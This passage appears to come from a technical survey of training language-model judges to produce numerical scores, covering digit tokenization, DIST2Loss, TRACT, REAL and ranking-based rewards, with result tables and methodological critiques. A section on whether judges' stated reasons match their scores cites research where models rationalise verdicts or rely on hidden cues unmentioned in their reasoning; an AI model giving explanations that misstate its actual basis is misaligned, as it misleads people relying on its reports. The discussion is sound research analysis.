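True distances help the most, but shuffled distances still produce more than half of the improvement on GSM8K and 97% of it on clock times. Most of the benefit on clocks must therefore come from something other than the true distances, such as the extra training signal on digits.

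### Scores with more than one digit

So far each score has been a single token. *Estimating Numbers without Regression* (2023) gives the example of $799, which a tokenizer may split into "79" and "9", leaving it with no token in common with $800. If the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, a loss that compares them digit by digit can badly misstate the distance. Suppose the correct number is 200:

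| Predicted number | Real distance | Sum of digit distances | Sum weighted by place value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 | 1 | 1 + 9 + 9 = 19 | 100 + 90 + 9 = 199 |
| 201 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

Weighting the digits by place value doesn't help when comparing 199 with 200. The real difference is −100 + 90 + 9 = −1, but taking the absolute value of each part stops them from cancelling and gives 100 + 90 + 9 = 199.

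During training, the model predicts each digit from the correct earlier digits. Suppose the correct answer is 200. A model that assigns equal probability to 199 and 200 splits its first-digit prediction between "1" and "2", but once given the "2", it predicts both zeros with certainty. A model that assigns equal probability to 100 and 200 makes the same predictions, so both get the same loss.

This problem can affect judges that score on a scale of 1 to 10 if the tokenizer splits "10" into "1" and "0". When the correct score is 10, NTL treats probability on "9" as eight points off and probability on "2" as one point off.

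The proposed remedies are partial. Chung and colleagues give more weight to digits in higher places and add a nearby number, such as 39 for 40, as an extra comparison. DEL also weights digits by place, including decimal places, which raised the smaller Qwen model's average from 55.1% to 55.4%. Zuo and colleagues tested a loss that rebuilds an estimate of the whole number from its digits, but a training step took 929 milliseconds, compared with 322 for cross-entropy. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses reinforcement learning with a reward computed from the finished number.

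Llama 3 and SmolLM3 avoid the split because their tokenizers have a single token for every whole number up to 999. But Zausinger and colleagues warn that tokens with large values can dominate NTL and destabilise training, so they recommend single-digit tokens. In Zuo and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, NTL did worse than cross-entropy on both models, with Llama 3 scoring 48.1% instead of 55.7%. A judge's loss can include only the numbers on the rating scale, so a single token for "10" should be safe there.

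### The evidence from reward modelling

Of these methods, only DIST2Loss has a published test on reward modelling. The main tests of NTL, DEL and Smooth MMD involve arithmetic, maths problems and other numerical tasks, except for NTL's test on humour ratings.

Chung and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer2, a set of about 21,000 responses that people scored from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. The model learned to give the total score, from 0 to 20, without first writing any reasoning. The researchers chose between two test responses by comparing their RAIL means. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 75.3% with cross-entropy to 85.3% with DIST2Loss. On pairs from MT-Bench, it rose only from 87.3% to 88.1%.

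Here the distances between the scores do seem to matter. With random distances, accuracy on RewardBench was 76.0%, so nearly all of the improvement disappeared.

The size of the improvement is less certain. It depends heavily on the weight of the distance term:

| Weight | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy (%) | 75.4 | 79.9 | 80.7 | 85.3 | 77.8 | 77.3 |

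Every weight beats cross-entropy, which is why Chung and colleagues describe the method as robust, but doubling the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 removes three quarters of the gain. They also acknowledge that their results come from single or limited runs. A gain of between 2 and 10 points is therefore a safer reading than 10. RewardBench tests only pairwise choices, so the experiment does not show whether the scores are closer to people's scores or whether their spread reflects uncertainty.

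## Combining reasoning with regression-aware training: TRACT

The DIST2Loss reward model and the models in the RAFT experiments gave their scores without writing any reasoning first. Judges such as Prometheus 2 write feedback before they score, and many users want to read that feedback. Chiang and colleagues developed TRACT, short for two-stage regression-aware fine-tuning with chain of thought, to find out whether a judge can write its reasoning and still benefit from training on squared error.

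### The combined loss

Each training example consists of a prompt x, a chain of thought c and the correct score y*. The training program feeds the model the prompt and the chain, then looks up the probabilities of "1" to "5" at the point where the score is due. The loss is

loss = λ · (μ − y*)² − log p(c, y* | x),

where μ = Σ p(s | x, c) · s is the RAIL mean after the chain, and λ is the weight of the squared error, which is 1 in the main experiments. The second term is ordinary cross-entropy on every token of the chain and on the score token.

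Suppose the correct score is 4 and, after the chain of thought, the model's mean predicted score is 3.7, with a probability of 0.40 on 4. The squared error is 0.09, and the cross-entropy on the score token is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. Each token of the chain adds its own cross-entropy.

The TRACT paper's introduction describes the cross-entropy term as covering only the chain of thought, but the formula also includes the score token. Including that token guards against RAFT's vanishing gradient.

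The chain in each example is fixed text, so the squared error trains the model to score after a given chain but gives no signal about which chains lead to better scores. The model learns to write chains only by imitating the ones in its training data.

The program finds the end of the chain by looking for the phrase "So the overall score is". The phrase comes from Feedback Collection, the Prometheus training set, for which Kim and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to include it in the last sentence of its feedback.

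Chiang and colleagues also tried training with cross-entropy first and then with squared error alone, but this damaged the model's reasoning. Some chains became very long or didn't end properly, and the model often left out the marker phrase, so the program couldn't tell where to read the score. In one example, the judge praised a response, wrote "(Score 5)" in the middle of its feedback and then gave a final score of 4. The same weights produce the reasoning and the score, so the judge needs the cross-entropy term to preserve its reasoning while the squared error changes its scores. The exact balance between the two losses matters less, since most of the six values of λ they tried, from 0.2 to 10, gave better results than both Prometheus 2 and a judge trained with cross-entropy alone.

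### Two stages of training

TRACT applies the combined loss twice:

1. In stage 1, the researchers start with a general model, which they call the seed model, and fine-tune it on the roughly 100,000 examples in Feedback Collection. The chains are GPT-4's feedback.
2. The stage 1 model then writes its own chain and score for every training prompt. The researchers discard its scores and pair each chain with the original correct score.
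3. In stage 2, they go back to the seed model and fine-tune it on these new examples with the same loss. The result is the TRACT judge.

Suppose the correct score for a response is 3, but the stage 1 model writes a favourable chain and gives it a 4. The stage 2 example then contains the favourable chain followed by a 3.

The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each stage took about 50 hours on one graphics card. The finished judge needs only one chain of thought per response but, like RAIL, requires access to the model's probabilities.

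### Why GPT-4's reasoning is misleading

The second stage repairs a mismatch between training and use. In stage 1, the model learns to score after reading GPT-4's chains, but when people use it, it has to score after its own. Chiang and colleagues measured the difference by having each model score the training responses twice, once after the chain from its training data and once after a new chain of its own. The table gives the RMSE against the correct scores:

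| | After the training chain | After the model's own chain |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 model (trained on GPT-4's chains) | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Stage 2 model (trained on the stage 1 model's chains) | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If a judge gave only whole-number scores and was never off by more than one point, an RMSE of 0.12 would mean that about 1.4% of its scores were wrong, 0.45 about 20%, and 0.63 about 40%. Always answering 3 would give an RMSE of 1.41, since the five scores are equally common.

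The stage 1 model probably scores so well after reading GPT-4's chains because of how GPT-4 wrote them. GPT-4 wrote both the responses and the feedback to fit a score given in the prompt. A model trained on this feedback can learn to infer the score from the feedback's tone, making little use of the response itself.

This shortcut fails when the model writes its own chain, because it hasn't been given the score. A chain written from the prompt alone can't add information about the correct score, but it can make the information in the prompt easier to use, for example by listing the errors in a response before the model weighs them.

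In stage 2, the model learns how well such chains predict the correct score. Suppose that when the stage 1 model writes a chain suitable for a 5, the correct score is 5 in half of the cases, 4 in 30% and 3 in 20%. Always reporting 5 would give an average squared error of 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.1. Reporting the mean, 4.3, would reduce it to 0.61. The model can't learn this adjustment from GPT-4's chains, because those chains nearly always fit the correct score.

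The figures in the table may still be somewhat optimistic. The stage 1 model was trained on the correct scores for these same prompts, so it may have memorised some of them, and its chains could then also reveal a little of the answer. Training one model on each half of the data and having each write chains for the other half would avoid this, but Chiang and colleagues don't report trying it.

The stage 1 model's chains don't seem to be much worse than GPT-4's. When GPT-4 graded 200 sampled examples from 1 to 5 for how well the feedback followed the rubric and fitted the response, its own chains averaged 4.78 and the stage 1 model's averaged 4.50. GPT-4 may have favoured its own writing. It also saw the original correct score attached to every chain, so it may have marked down some of the stage 1 model's chains for not matching a score the model never gave.

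### Results on the judge test sets

The main experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same seed model as the smaller Prometheus 2. The table gives Pearson correlations with the reference scores:

| | Feedback Bench | FLASK | Vicuna Bench | MT Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no reasoning | 0.890 | 0.355 | 0.429 | 0.279 | 0.488 |
| Cross-entropy, with reasoning | 0.872 | 0.413 | 0.463 | 0.480 | 0.557 |
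| Prometheus 2 | 0.845 | 0.512 | 0.488 | 0.519 | 0.591 |
| RAFT, no reasoning | 0.932 | 0.509 | 0.567 | 0.483 | 0.623 |
| TRACT | 0.931 | 0.518 | 0.593 | 0.555 | 0.650 |

TRACT has the highest average, 0.093 above cross-entropy training with reasoning, the usual way to train a judge. RAFT comes second without writing any reasoning. Its average is higher than that of Prometheus 2, which had extra pairwise training data, and it produces a score in a single step, while Prometheus 2 writes a paragraph.

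However, the comparison is not quite fair to cross-entropy. RAFT and TRACT report the mean of the score distribution, while the first three judges sample one score at temperature 1, after excluding the least likely tokens. Chiang and colleagues treat this as an approximation of the mode, but a random draw adds noise that the mode and the mean don't have. They don't report the RAIL mean for either cross-entropy judge in the table, so it is unclear how much of RAFT's lead comes from its training loss and how much from reporting the mean. They also gave Prometheus 2 only one chain per response, whereas its developers average the scores from three.

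TRACT's lead is also smaller by Kendall's τ, where it averages 0.500, compared with 0.493 for Prometheus 2 and 0.484 for RAFT. Ties probably explain part of the smaller lead, since they help judges that give whole-number scores.

### Removing one part at a time

Chiang and colleagues tested the parts of TRACT by changing the chains, the loss or the way they read the score. "Own" chains in this table are those of the stage 1 model:

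| Training chains | Loss | Reported score | Average Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's | Cross-entropy | Random draw | 0.557 |
| GPT-4's | Combined | Mean | 0.556 |
| Own | Cross-entropy | Random draw | 0.521 |
| Own | Cross-entropy | Mean | 0.617 |
| Own | Combined | Mean | 0.650 |
| Own, without restarting from the seed model | Combined | Mean | 0.515 |

With GPT-4's chains of thought, adding the squared error and reporting the mean makes no difference on average (0.556 with these changes, 0.557 without). Training on squared error and writing reasoning both help in other settings, but when the reasoning comes from GPT-4, the combination does much worse than RAFT, which trains on squared error without reasoning and reaches 0.623.

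The two judges trained on their own chains with cross-entropy differ only in whether the program takes the mean score or draws one at random, and taking the mean raises the average correlation by 0.096. On FLASK, the correlation is 0.468 with the mean and 0.358 with a random draw. If a drawn score is the mean plus a random deviation unrelated to the reference score, drawing multiplies the correlation by the ratio of the standard deviation of the means to that of the drawn scores. That ratio is 0.358 / 0.468, or 0.765. Its square, 0.585, is the share of the variance in the drawn scores that comes from the means, so chance accounts for roughly 40%.

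So this judge still spreads its probability over several scores after it has written a chain, whereas reasoning left GPT-4o with a very narrow distribution in the judgment distribution study. The spread makes sense because similar chains come before different scores in the judge's training data, so a chain may not determine the score.

Chiang and colleagues conclude that training a model on its own chains is harmful with cross-entropy and helpful only with the combined loss. Their figures show that harm only when the program draws a single score. When it reports the mean, the judge trained on its own chains with cross-entropy reaches 0.617, higher than Prometheus 2, and the combined loss adds 0.033. Most of TRACT's advantage over ordinary cross-entropy training therefore comes from using the model's own chains and reporting the mean, and a smaller part comes from the squared error.

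Restarting from the seed model is essential. Continuing from the stage 1 model instead lowered the average to 0.515. On Feedback Bench, this further training reduced the stage 1 model's correlation from 0.879 to 0.674.

The paper doesn't explain this drop. One possibility is that cross-entropy initially changes a model little when it is trained on chains it wrote itself, since on average they are already as probable as they should be. At first, the training would then mostly change the scores, much like the sequential training that damaged the judge's reasoning. A model that starts from the seed still has to learn to write these chains, so the cross-entropy term would affect it more. This explanation may be wrong, because cross-entropy would start to correct the reasoning as soon as it drifted, though it is unclear whether that would be enough to prevent the damage.

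### How much does the reasoning add?

RAFT without reasoning is the best comparison for this question because, like TRACT, it trains on squared error and reports the mean. TRACT's average is 0.027 higher. TRACT leads by 0.072 on MT Bench, 0.026 on Vicuna Bench and 0.009 on FLASK, and trails by 0.001 on Feedback Bench. About two thirds of the total gain comes from MT Bench.

MT Bench has multi-turn conversations and includes maths and coding questions, so reasoning might well be more useful there. The results with a second seed model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, don't support this explanation:

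| | Feedback Bench | FLASK | Vicuna Bench | MT Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, no reasoning, mean | 0.689 | 0.445 | 0.487 | 0.583 | 0.551 |
| Cross-entropy, no reasoning | 0.857 | 0.433 | 0.423 | 0.556 | 0.567 |
| Cross-entropy, with reasoning | 0.834 | 0.484 | 0.483 | 0.494 | 0.574 |
| RAFT, no reasoning | 0.918 | 0.493 | 0.541 | 0.614 | 0.642 |
| TRACT | 0.917 | 0.493 | 0.650 | 0.639 | 0.675 |

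(The paper's table for Llama seems to have the labels for Pearson and Spearman the wrong way round. These are the figures that match the gain of 0.100 given in its text.)

TRACT again leads, by 0.033 over RAFT, but most of the gain now comes from Vicuna Bench and little from MT Bench. These two sets have only 320 responses each. For the Mistral judges on MT Bench, the usual formula gives 95% intervals of about 0.47 to 0.63 for TRACT and 0.39 to 0.56 for RAFT. Because the judges scored the same responses, a paired test could distinguish TRACT and RAFT better than these intervals do, but the paper doesn't report one. The average also gives each small set as much weight as FLASK, which has 2,000 responses. Weighting the sets by size reduces TRACT's lead over RAFT to about 0.01 for both seed models.

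On both sets where reasoning helped, the reference scores come from GPT-4 or another proprietary model, so reasoning may have made the judge score more like those models without making it agree better with people.

The Llama results also show no sign of a benefit from cross-entropy training on the three test sets other than Feedback Bench, which resembles the training data. The model averages 0.505 on these sets without fine-tuning. After cross-entropy training on 100,000 examples, it averages 0.471 without reasoning and 0.487 with it. This drop may not mean that the training made its judgments worse, because the untrained model has the advantage of reporting its mean. On the same sets, RAFT averages 0.549 and TRACT 0.594.

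RewardBench, the pairwise test, gives the opposite answer about reasoning. The judges scored the two responses to each prompt separately, and the program checked whether the better one got the higher score. With Mistral as the seed model, the accuracies were:

| Accuracy (%) | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, with reasoning | 62.9 | 30.5 | 12.0 | 36.8 | 35.5 |
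| RAFT, no reasoning | 88.3 | 58.1 | 80.7 | 82.8 | 77.5 |
| TRACT | 92.7 | 54.2 | 75.9 | 71.6 | 73.6 |

RAFT does best in every category except ordinary chat, and its largest lead is on the reasoning problems, where one would expect a written analysis to help most. Chiang and colleagues compare TRACT only with Prometheus 2, which scored 72.0% as a pairwise judge, and CLoud, a reward model that writes a critique before its score, which reached 75.9%. They don't discuss RAFT's higher result, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that judges scoring one response at a time often did better on RewardBench without a chain of thought. The very low accuracies for cross-entropy are probably due to ties, which are common with whole-number scores and presumably count as misses.

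Chiang and colleagues sampled one to five chains per response, averaged each judge's scores over them, and repeated the experiment with four random seeds. The correlations of Prometheus 2 and the cross-entropy judge rose with the number of chains, while TRACT's stayed about the same. TRACT with one chain did better than the cross-entropy judge with several, but the researchers claim an advantage over Prometheus 2 only when the number of chains is small.

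Some of the rise for the other two judges probably comes from averaging out their random draws, which TRACT doesn't have. But if TRACT's mean varied much from one chain to the next, averaging should have helped it too. Either its chains nearly always lead to the same conclusion, or its score depends mostly on the response and only slightly on the chain. The paper doesn't include a simple test that could tell which, giving the judge a chain that reaches a different conclusion and seeing whether its score changes.

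RAFT is therefore a strong choice for someone who only needs a number. It takes half as much training time as TRACT, and scores almost as well on the judge test sets and better on RewardBench. Another option, which needs even less training, is to leave the judge unchanged and correct its scores afterwards. *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post Hoc Score Calibration* fits a regression model to a judge's rationale and score, and reports results competitive with TRACT.

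### Do the stated reasons match the score?

The stronger argument for TRACT is that it gives reasons as well as a score. The usefulness of those reasons depends on whether they explain the score, and TRACT's training makes it doubtful that they do.

TRACT's chains of thought derive from feedback that GPT-4 wrote to justify a score that was already fixed. The stage 1 model learns to write the same kind of text without knowing the score, so its first few words may in effect settle the score. Feedback that opens with "The response effectively" already points to a high score. The rest may then justify that first impression and add little to the assessment.

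Stage 2 further weakens the connection between the chain and the score. In its training data, the chain comes from the stage 1 model and the score from the original dataset, so neither determined the other. This teaches the judge to discount its own reasoning. In the earlier example, a chain suitable for a 5 leads to a reported score of 4.3, but nothing in the feedback explains the 0.7 difference. The discount reflects how often similar chains have been too favorable, and no chain in the judge's training data mentions it. A reader who sees only praise next to a 4.3 can't tell what, if anything, is wrong with the response.

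This problem also occurs outside TRACT. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a paper about judges that rationalise their scores, cites earlier work in which language models relied on hidden cues to reach an answer but did not mention them in their reasoning.

Chiang and colleagues don't measure how well TRACT's reasoning matches its scores, but other researchers have studied this in judges that weren't trained this way. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve models compare pairs of responses in seven languages and explain each verdict. A separate program then inferred the verdict from the explanation alone. Its answer matched the judge's verdict in 60% to 87% of cases, depending on the judge.

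People were better than the program at recovering the judges' verdicts from their explanations. When a judge had disagreed with the human label, readers recovered its verdict from 87% of its explanations and the correct verdict from only 2%. So the explanations usually matched the verdicts, but they didn't help readers notice when a verdict was wrong. Asking for explanations didn't reliably improve the verdicts either. When the judges assessed all five criteria in one call, it raised average agreement with people by 1.4 points on a 100-point measure, mostly because three weak judges gave more usable answers, but it lowered agreement by 1.5 points when they assessed each criterion in a separate call.

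These judges choose between two responses or declare a tie. An explanation can easily support one of three verdicts, but numerical scores are harder to match. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges assess medical and scientific answers against the criteria in a rubric, giving either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. A stronger model then checked whether each critique supported the verdict or rating. The critiques matched true-or-false verdicts better than ratings in seven of eight settings. If explanations often fail to support a 7 out of 10, they will probably fail more often to support a mean of 3.7 out of 5.

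The same study also varied whether the judge wrote its critique before or after the verdict. Writing the critique after the verdict made the two match better in seven of eight settings, and gave the most accurate verdicts in five of eight. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critique can anchor a weaker judge's verdict, which can't happen when the verdict comes first.

This suggests that a RAFT judge could also provide both a good score and an explanation, by scoring the response first and writing its feedback afterwards. The feedback would clearly be a justification of a score already given, but TRACT's training chains began as justifications too. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods.

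Reasoning before scoring is worthwhile only if the judge learns which chains lead to accurate scores. The judge can't learn this from TRACT, because TRACT fixes the chains before the training in each stage begins. Zhang and colleagues make this criticism in their work on REAL, which lets the judge try different chains during training and rewards those that bring its score closer to the correct one.

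## Reinforcement learning with a distance-based reward: REAL

In reinforcement learning, the judge writes several chains of thought for the same response and gives a score after each one. A program computes a reward for every attempt, and training makes the chains with higher rewards more likely. The judge can therefore find useful chains that are not in its training data.

The usual reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else. This works for maths problems but poorly for grading. If the correct score is 5, a 4 and a 1 both get 0. Like any exact-match measure, the reward also favours the mode over the mean when raters disagree. And once a judge is usually right, most of its chains get a reward of 1, so there are few differences in reward to learn from.

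Some researchers give partial reward for near misses. In *FairJudge* (2026), the reward falls linearly with the distance between the judge's whole-number score and the correct one. *Evaluating the Expressive Appropriateness of Speech in Rich Contexts* (2026) uses a reward that falls exponentially with that distance. When the correct score is 4, an answer of 4 gets a reward of 2, a 3 gets about 0.74 and a 1 gets about 0.10. But these rewards depend only on the number the judge writes, so a 5 gets the same reward whether the judge assigned it a high or a low probability.

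### A reward from the score distribution

REAL, short for regression-aware reinforcement learning, uses the judge's probabilities for all the scores. Zhang and colleagues presented it in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. The reward for a chain c is

r(c) = −(μ − y*)² + λ · log p(y* | x, c),

where μ is the RAIL mean after the chain, y* is the correct score, and λ is 1 in the main experiments. With λ = 1, this is TRACT's loss with the sign reversed and without the part that makes the judge imitate a given chain.

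Suppose the correct score is 5, and the judge writes three chains that all make "5" the most probable score:

| Chain | Probability of "5" | Rest on | Mean | Squared error | REAL reward | Upward push on "5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | "4" | 4.9 | 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.8 | "4" | 4.8 | 0.04 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.8 | "1" | 4.2 | 0.64 | −0.86 | 1.22 |

With greedy decoding, all three chains lead to a 5 and receive a right-or-wrong reward of 1. If the program samples the score instead, A receives the reward in 90% of attempts, and B and C each receive it in 80%. Training then favours A on average, though with a lot of noise, but a right-or-wrong reward can never distinguish B from C. REAL distinguishes all three after one attempt each.

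A gets a higher reward than B mainly because of the log-probability term, which ignores distance and accounts for about 0.12 of the 0.15 difference. The difference between B and C comes entirely from the squared error.

### The two parts of the gradient

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward comes from outside the model, for example from a program that checks an answer. REAL's reward depends on the judge's own probabilities, so a change to the model's weights changes the reward even when the chain stays the same. The average reward is Σ p(c | x) · r(c), and the product rule gives its gradient two parts:

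Σ p(c | x) · [ r(c) · ∇ log p(c | x) + ∇ r(c) ].

The first part changes which chains the judge writes. In the main experiments, the program samples 16 chains for each prompt and calculates each chain's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the others. If A and B were the only chains, their advantages would be +0.15 and −0.15. The program then divides the advantages by their standard deviation and limits them to between −1 and 1. Training makes chains with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

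The second part adjusts only the score that follows the chain, as supervised training would. It raises the logit of "5" about ten times as strongly after chain C as after chain A (last column of the table). Zhang and colleagues point out that TRACT's squared-error training corresponds to this second part alone, applied to fixed chains. In their main experiments, they give the second part a weight β of only 0.01.

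### Squared error and correlation

Correlation describes a whole set of scores, so it can't be used as the reward for a single response. A lemma by Zhang and colleagues shows that squared error can take its place. Let m(x, c) be the expected true score given the prompt x and the chain c. Of all predictions based on x and c, m has the lowest expected squared error and the highest Pearson correlation with the true scores. The only other predictions with the same correlation are those of the form a · m + b, where a is positive.

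The proof relies on the fact that a prediction ŷ has the same covariance with m as with the true score. It follows that

correlation(ŷ, y*) = correlation(ŷ, m) · σ(m) / σ(y*),

where σ is the standard deviation. The judge can't change the last factor, and the correlation with m is at most 1, which ŷ reaches when it is a rising straight-line function of m. The formula also gives a ceiling. If 36% of the variance in the true scores is noise that nothing in the prompt could predict, no judge can get above √0.64, or 0.8. Adding the log-probability term doesn't change the optimum, because a judge whose probabilities match the true score frequencies maximises both terms.

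The lemma assumes that, given the prompt, the chain of thought is independent of the true score. This is reasonable when the judge writes the chain from the prompt alone. But then m(x, c) is the same for every chain for a given prompt, so an ideal judge would give the same score with any chain or none. The chain adds computation but no information about the true score, and the lemma doesn't show whether the extra computation helps.

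The assumption fails for the feedback in the Prometheus data, which GPT-4 wrote to fit a given score. It could also fail on REAL's training prompts if the starting model has memorised some of their correct scores.

If the assumption holds, any variation in score between chains is error, and averaging over chains should reduce it. For the 7-billion-parameter judge, averaging ten chains raised the mean Pearson correlation only from 0.679 to 0.681 and lowered the RMSE from 0.968 to 0.964. Such a small drop in RMSE suggests that scores typically vary by only about 0.1 points between chains, so nearly all of the remaining error is common to every chain.

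### Results on three models

Zhang and colleagues trained REAL on the Prometheus data and tested it on the usual four sets. The Mistral judge started from a TRACT model, and the Qwen3 judges started from models that the paper labels RAFT. "Standard RL" uses the right-or-wrong reward. All the judges in the table reason before scoring and report the RAIL mean, and the figures are Pearson correlations times 100:

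| | Feedback Bench | FLASK | Vicuna Bench | MT Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TRACT | 93.9 | 50.7 | 56.2 | 52.1 | 63.2 |
| Mistral-7B, standard RL | 93.7 | 51.6 | 58.0 | 52.9 | 64.1 |
| Mistral-7B, REAL | 93.2 | 56.0 | 63.3 | 59.3 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, TRACT | 94.9 | 51.4 | 50.5 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, standard RL | 94.0 | 52.3 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, REAL | 92.0 | 53.8 | 60.5 | 61.7 | 67.0 |
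| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 63.4 | 54.3 | 50.8 | 42.5 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, RAFT | 85.4 | 52.1 | 51.9 | 61.1 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, REAL | 91.1 | 58.9 | 65.1 | 68.9 | 71.0 |

REAL has the highest average for each model. With the two smaller models, it does slightly worse than TRACT on Feedback Bench, which resembles the training data, but better on the other three sets. So its benefit is in scoring unfamiliar responses. With Mistral, REAL beats TRACT by 5.3 points on FLASK, the largest set. Weighting the four sets by size only reduces its lead from 4.7 points to about 4.0.

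The largest model's gain of 18.3 points over its untrained version comes mostly from Feedback Bench and MT Bench. On FLASK the gain is only 4.6 points, and the untrained model has the higher Spearman's ρ, 60.4 against 58.6. The researchers ran neither TRACT nor standard RL at this size because of the cost.

On ArenaHard 2.0, a newer benchmark, the Mistral REAL judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 81 to 98 of 750 cases, depending on which model had written the responses. TRACT agreed on 56 to 85. REAL did better, but its agreement of 11% to 13% is still low.

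### Which RAFT, and which TRACT?

Zhang and colleagues use "RAFT" to mean training on written reasoning with the combined loss, which is the first stage of TRACT. The label is misleading because the judge in the original method gives a score without reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' RAFT row for Mistral averages 55.6, and its Pearson correlations on all four test sets match those Chiang and colleagues reported for a judge trained on GPT-4's chains of thought. In that earlier paper, RAFT without reasoning averaged 62.3.

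On Mistral, REAL leads the weaker version of RAFT by 12.3 points and the stronger version by 5.6. Its 8.4-point gain over RAFT on Qwen3-32B is probably also measured against the weaker version. The REAL paper doesn't include a RAFT judge without reasoning for any model, so it doesn't show how well the Qwen3 judges could do if they only gave a score. It also doesn't test REAL on RewardBench, where RAFT without reasoning beat TRACT.

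The TRACT figures also differ between the papers. Chiang and colleagues reported an average of 65.0 for Mistral, while the rerun for the REAL paper averaged 63.2. The rerun did slightly better on Feedback Bench and between 1.1 and 3.4 points worse on the other sets. One possible reason is that the original used LoRA, while Zhang and colleagues say they trained all the weights in their experiments. REAL beats the published TRACT average by 2.9 points.

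### Where the improvement comes from

The paper's experiments on Mistral make it possible to separate two changes, using the distance between scores and using the score probabilities:

| Method | Uses distance | Uses score probabilities | Average Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RL, right-or-wrong reward | No | No | 64.1 |
| Standard RL, squared error of the decoded score | Yes | No | 63.4 |
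| JEPO, log probability of the correct score | No | Yes | 66.3 |
| REAL with λ = 0, squared error of the mean | Yes | Yes | 66.0 |
| REAL | Yes | Yes | 67.9 |

A distance-based reward does little on its own. With a squared-error reward on the most probable score, the judge barely improved on the TRACT model it started from, at 63.2. Zhang and colleagues explain that many reasoning chains already lead to the correct score, so they still receive identical rewards.

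JEPO is an earlier method for training on answers that a program can't easily check, such as proofs. It ignores the distance between scores, yet it achieves about two thirds of REAL's improvement over TRACT. So most of the benefit seems to come from using the probabilities, and a smaller part from combining them with distance. The comparison is imperfect because JEPO has no official code, so Zhang and colleagues had to reimplement it, and because its gradient differs from REAL's in other ways.

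The second part of the gradient also matters less than the theory might suggest. Without it, the average is still 67.3. Training on the chains can also change the scores, since both depend on the same model parameters. With β = 1, the weight in the exact formula, the average falls to 66.7, but the RMSE improves from 0.968 to 0.935. By the lemma, the same prediction is best for both correlation and error when a judge can reach the optimum. These judges are far from the optimum, and the setting with the better correlation has the larger error.

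Using more chains per prompt raised the average from 63.7 with 4 chains, hardly better than TRACT, to 67.2 with 8 and 67.9 with 16. It also helped to train only on prompts where some of the sampled scores were right and others wrong. With 8 chains, this gave an average of 67.2, compared with 65.5 when training on every prompt.

Reinforcement learning doesn't replace the earlier supervised training. Starting from a Mistral model with only a brief warm-up, REAL raised the average from 52.1 to 58.8, still well below TRACT's.

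Training a 7-billion-parameter judge with REAL took about 100 GPU-hours on eight A100 graphics cards, the same as standard RL. Training the 32-billion-parameter judge took about 500 GPU-hours on sixteen cards. The figure for the Mistral judge doesn't include training the TRACT model it started from. Once trained, the judge needs only one chain of thought to score each response.

### Rewards that use only the order of scores

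A judge can also learn to give scores without reference scores. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, used 22,000 pairs of responses in which one was worse by design. For chatbot prompts, the worse response was a language model's answer to an altered version of the instruction. For maths problems, it was a response with a wrong final answer. J1's pointwise judge reasons about each response separately and scores it from 0 to 10. The judge earns a reward of 1 if it gives the better response the higher score.

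On PPE Correctness, a set of response pairs from maths, science, coding and other tasks with checkable answers, the 8-billion-parameter pointwise judge ordered 53.8% of pairs correctly, up from 42.9% before training. Ties fell from 25.1% to 9.4%. A pairwise judge trained on the same data picked the better response in both orders for only 43.9% of pairs, even though its reward required it to be right both times. Its accuracy was about 58% when it saw each pair in just one order. The pointwise judge would score about the same if ties counted as half, so its advantage is in consistency.

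J1's reward depends on the order of the scores, not the distance between them. Scoring the better response 9 and the worse one 2 earns the same reward as scoring them 6 and 5. If the judge halved every score, its rewards wouldn't change. This training doesn't tie a 7 to a particular level of quality, so the scores can rank responses but aren't suitable for a pass mark.

*PoLi-RL* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines a distance-based reward with one for putting scores in the right order. The model rates from 1 to 5 how similar two sentences are in a given respect. For example, a sentence about a basketball player taking a three-point shot and one about a player taking a free throw describe similar actions, but at different distances from the basket. In the first stage of training, the reward falls linearly with the distance between the model's score and the correct one, and the model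 gets a bonus for correctly judging whether the sentences are similar at all. The second stage also ranks the model's scores for 24 different examples and rewards each score by how close its rank is to the true one.

The Spearman correlations (times 100) for Qwen3-8B were:

| Training | Spearman |
|---|---|
| None | 37.9 |
| RL with only a ranking reward for the whole batch | 38.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 40.4 |
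| RL with only the distance reward | 44.2 |
| Supervised regression with a Pearson correlation loss | 46.4 |
| Full PoLi-RL | 48.2 |

The ranking reward fails on its own, probably because one reward for a whole batch doesn't show which scores were good. A distance reward on written scores works well here, although it added almost nothing to TRACT. This may be because training here starts from an untrained model, whose scores are often wrong by different amounts and so earn different rewards, while TRACT had already learned to score this kind of training data well.

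PoLi-RL's lead over supervised regression is only 1.7 points. Song and colleagues attribute it to better reasoning, but they prompt the model to output only an answer such as "yes(4)", so it is unclear how much reasoning was involved. Errors in the data also lowered every method's score. On a corrected version of the dataset, the untrained model reached 64.4 and PoLi-RL reached 76.1.

### Rewards for whole numbers

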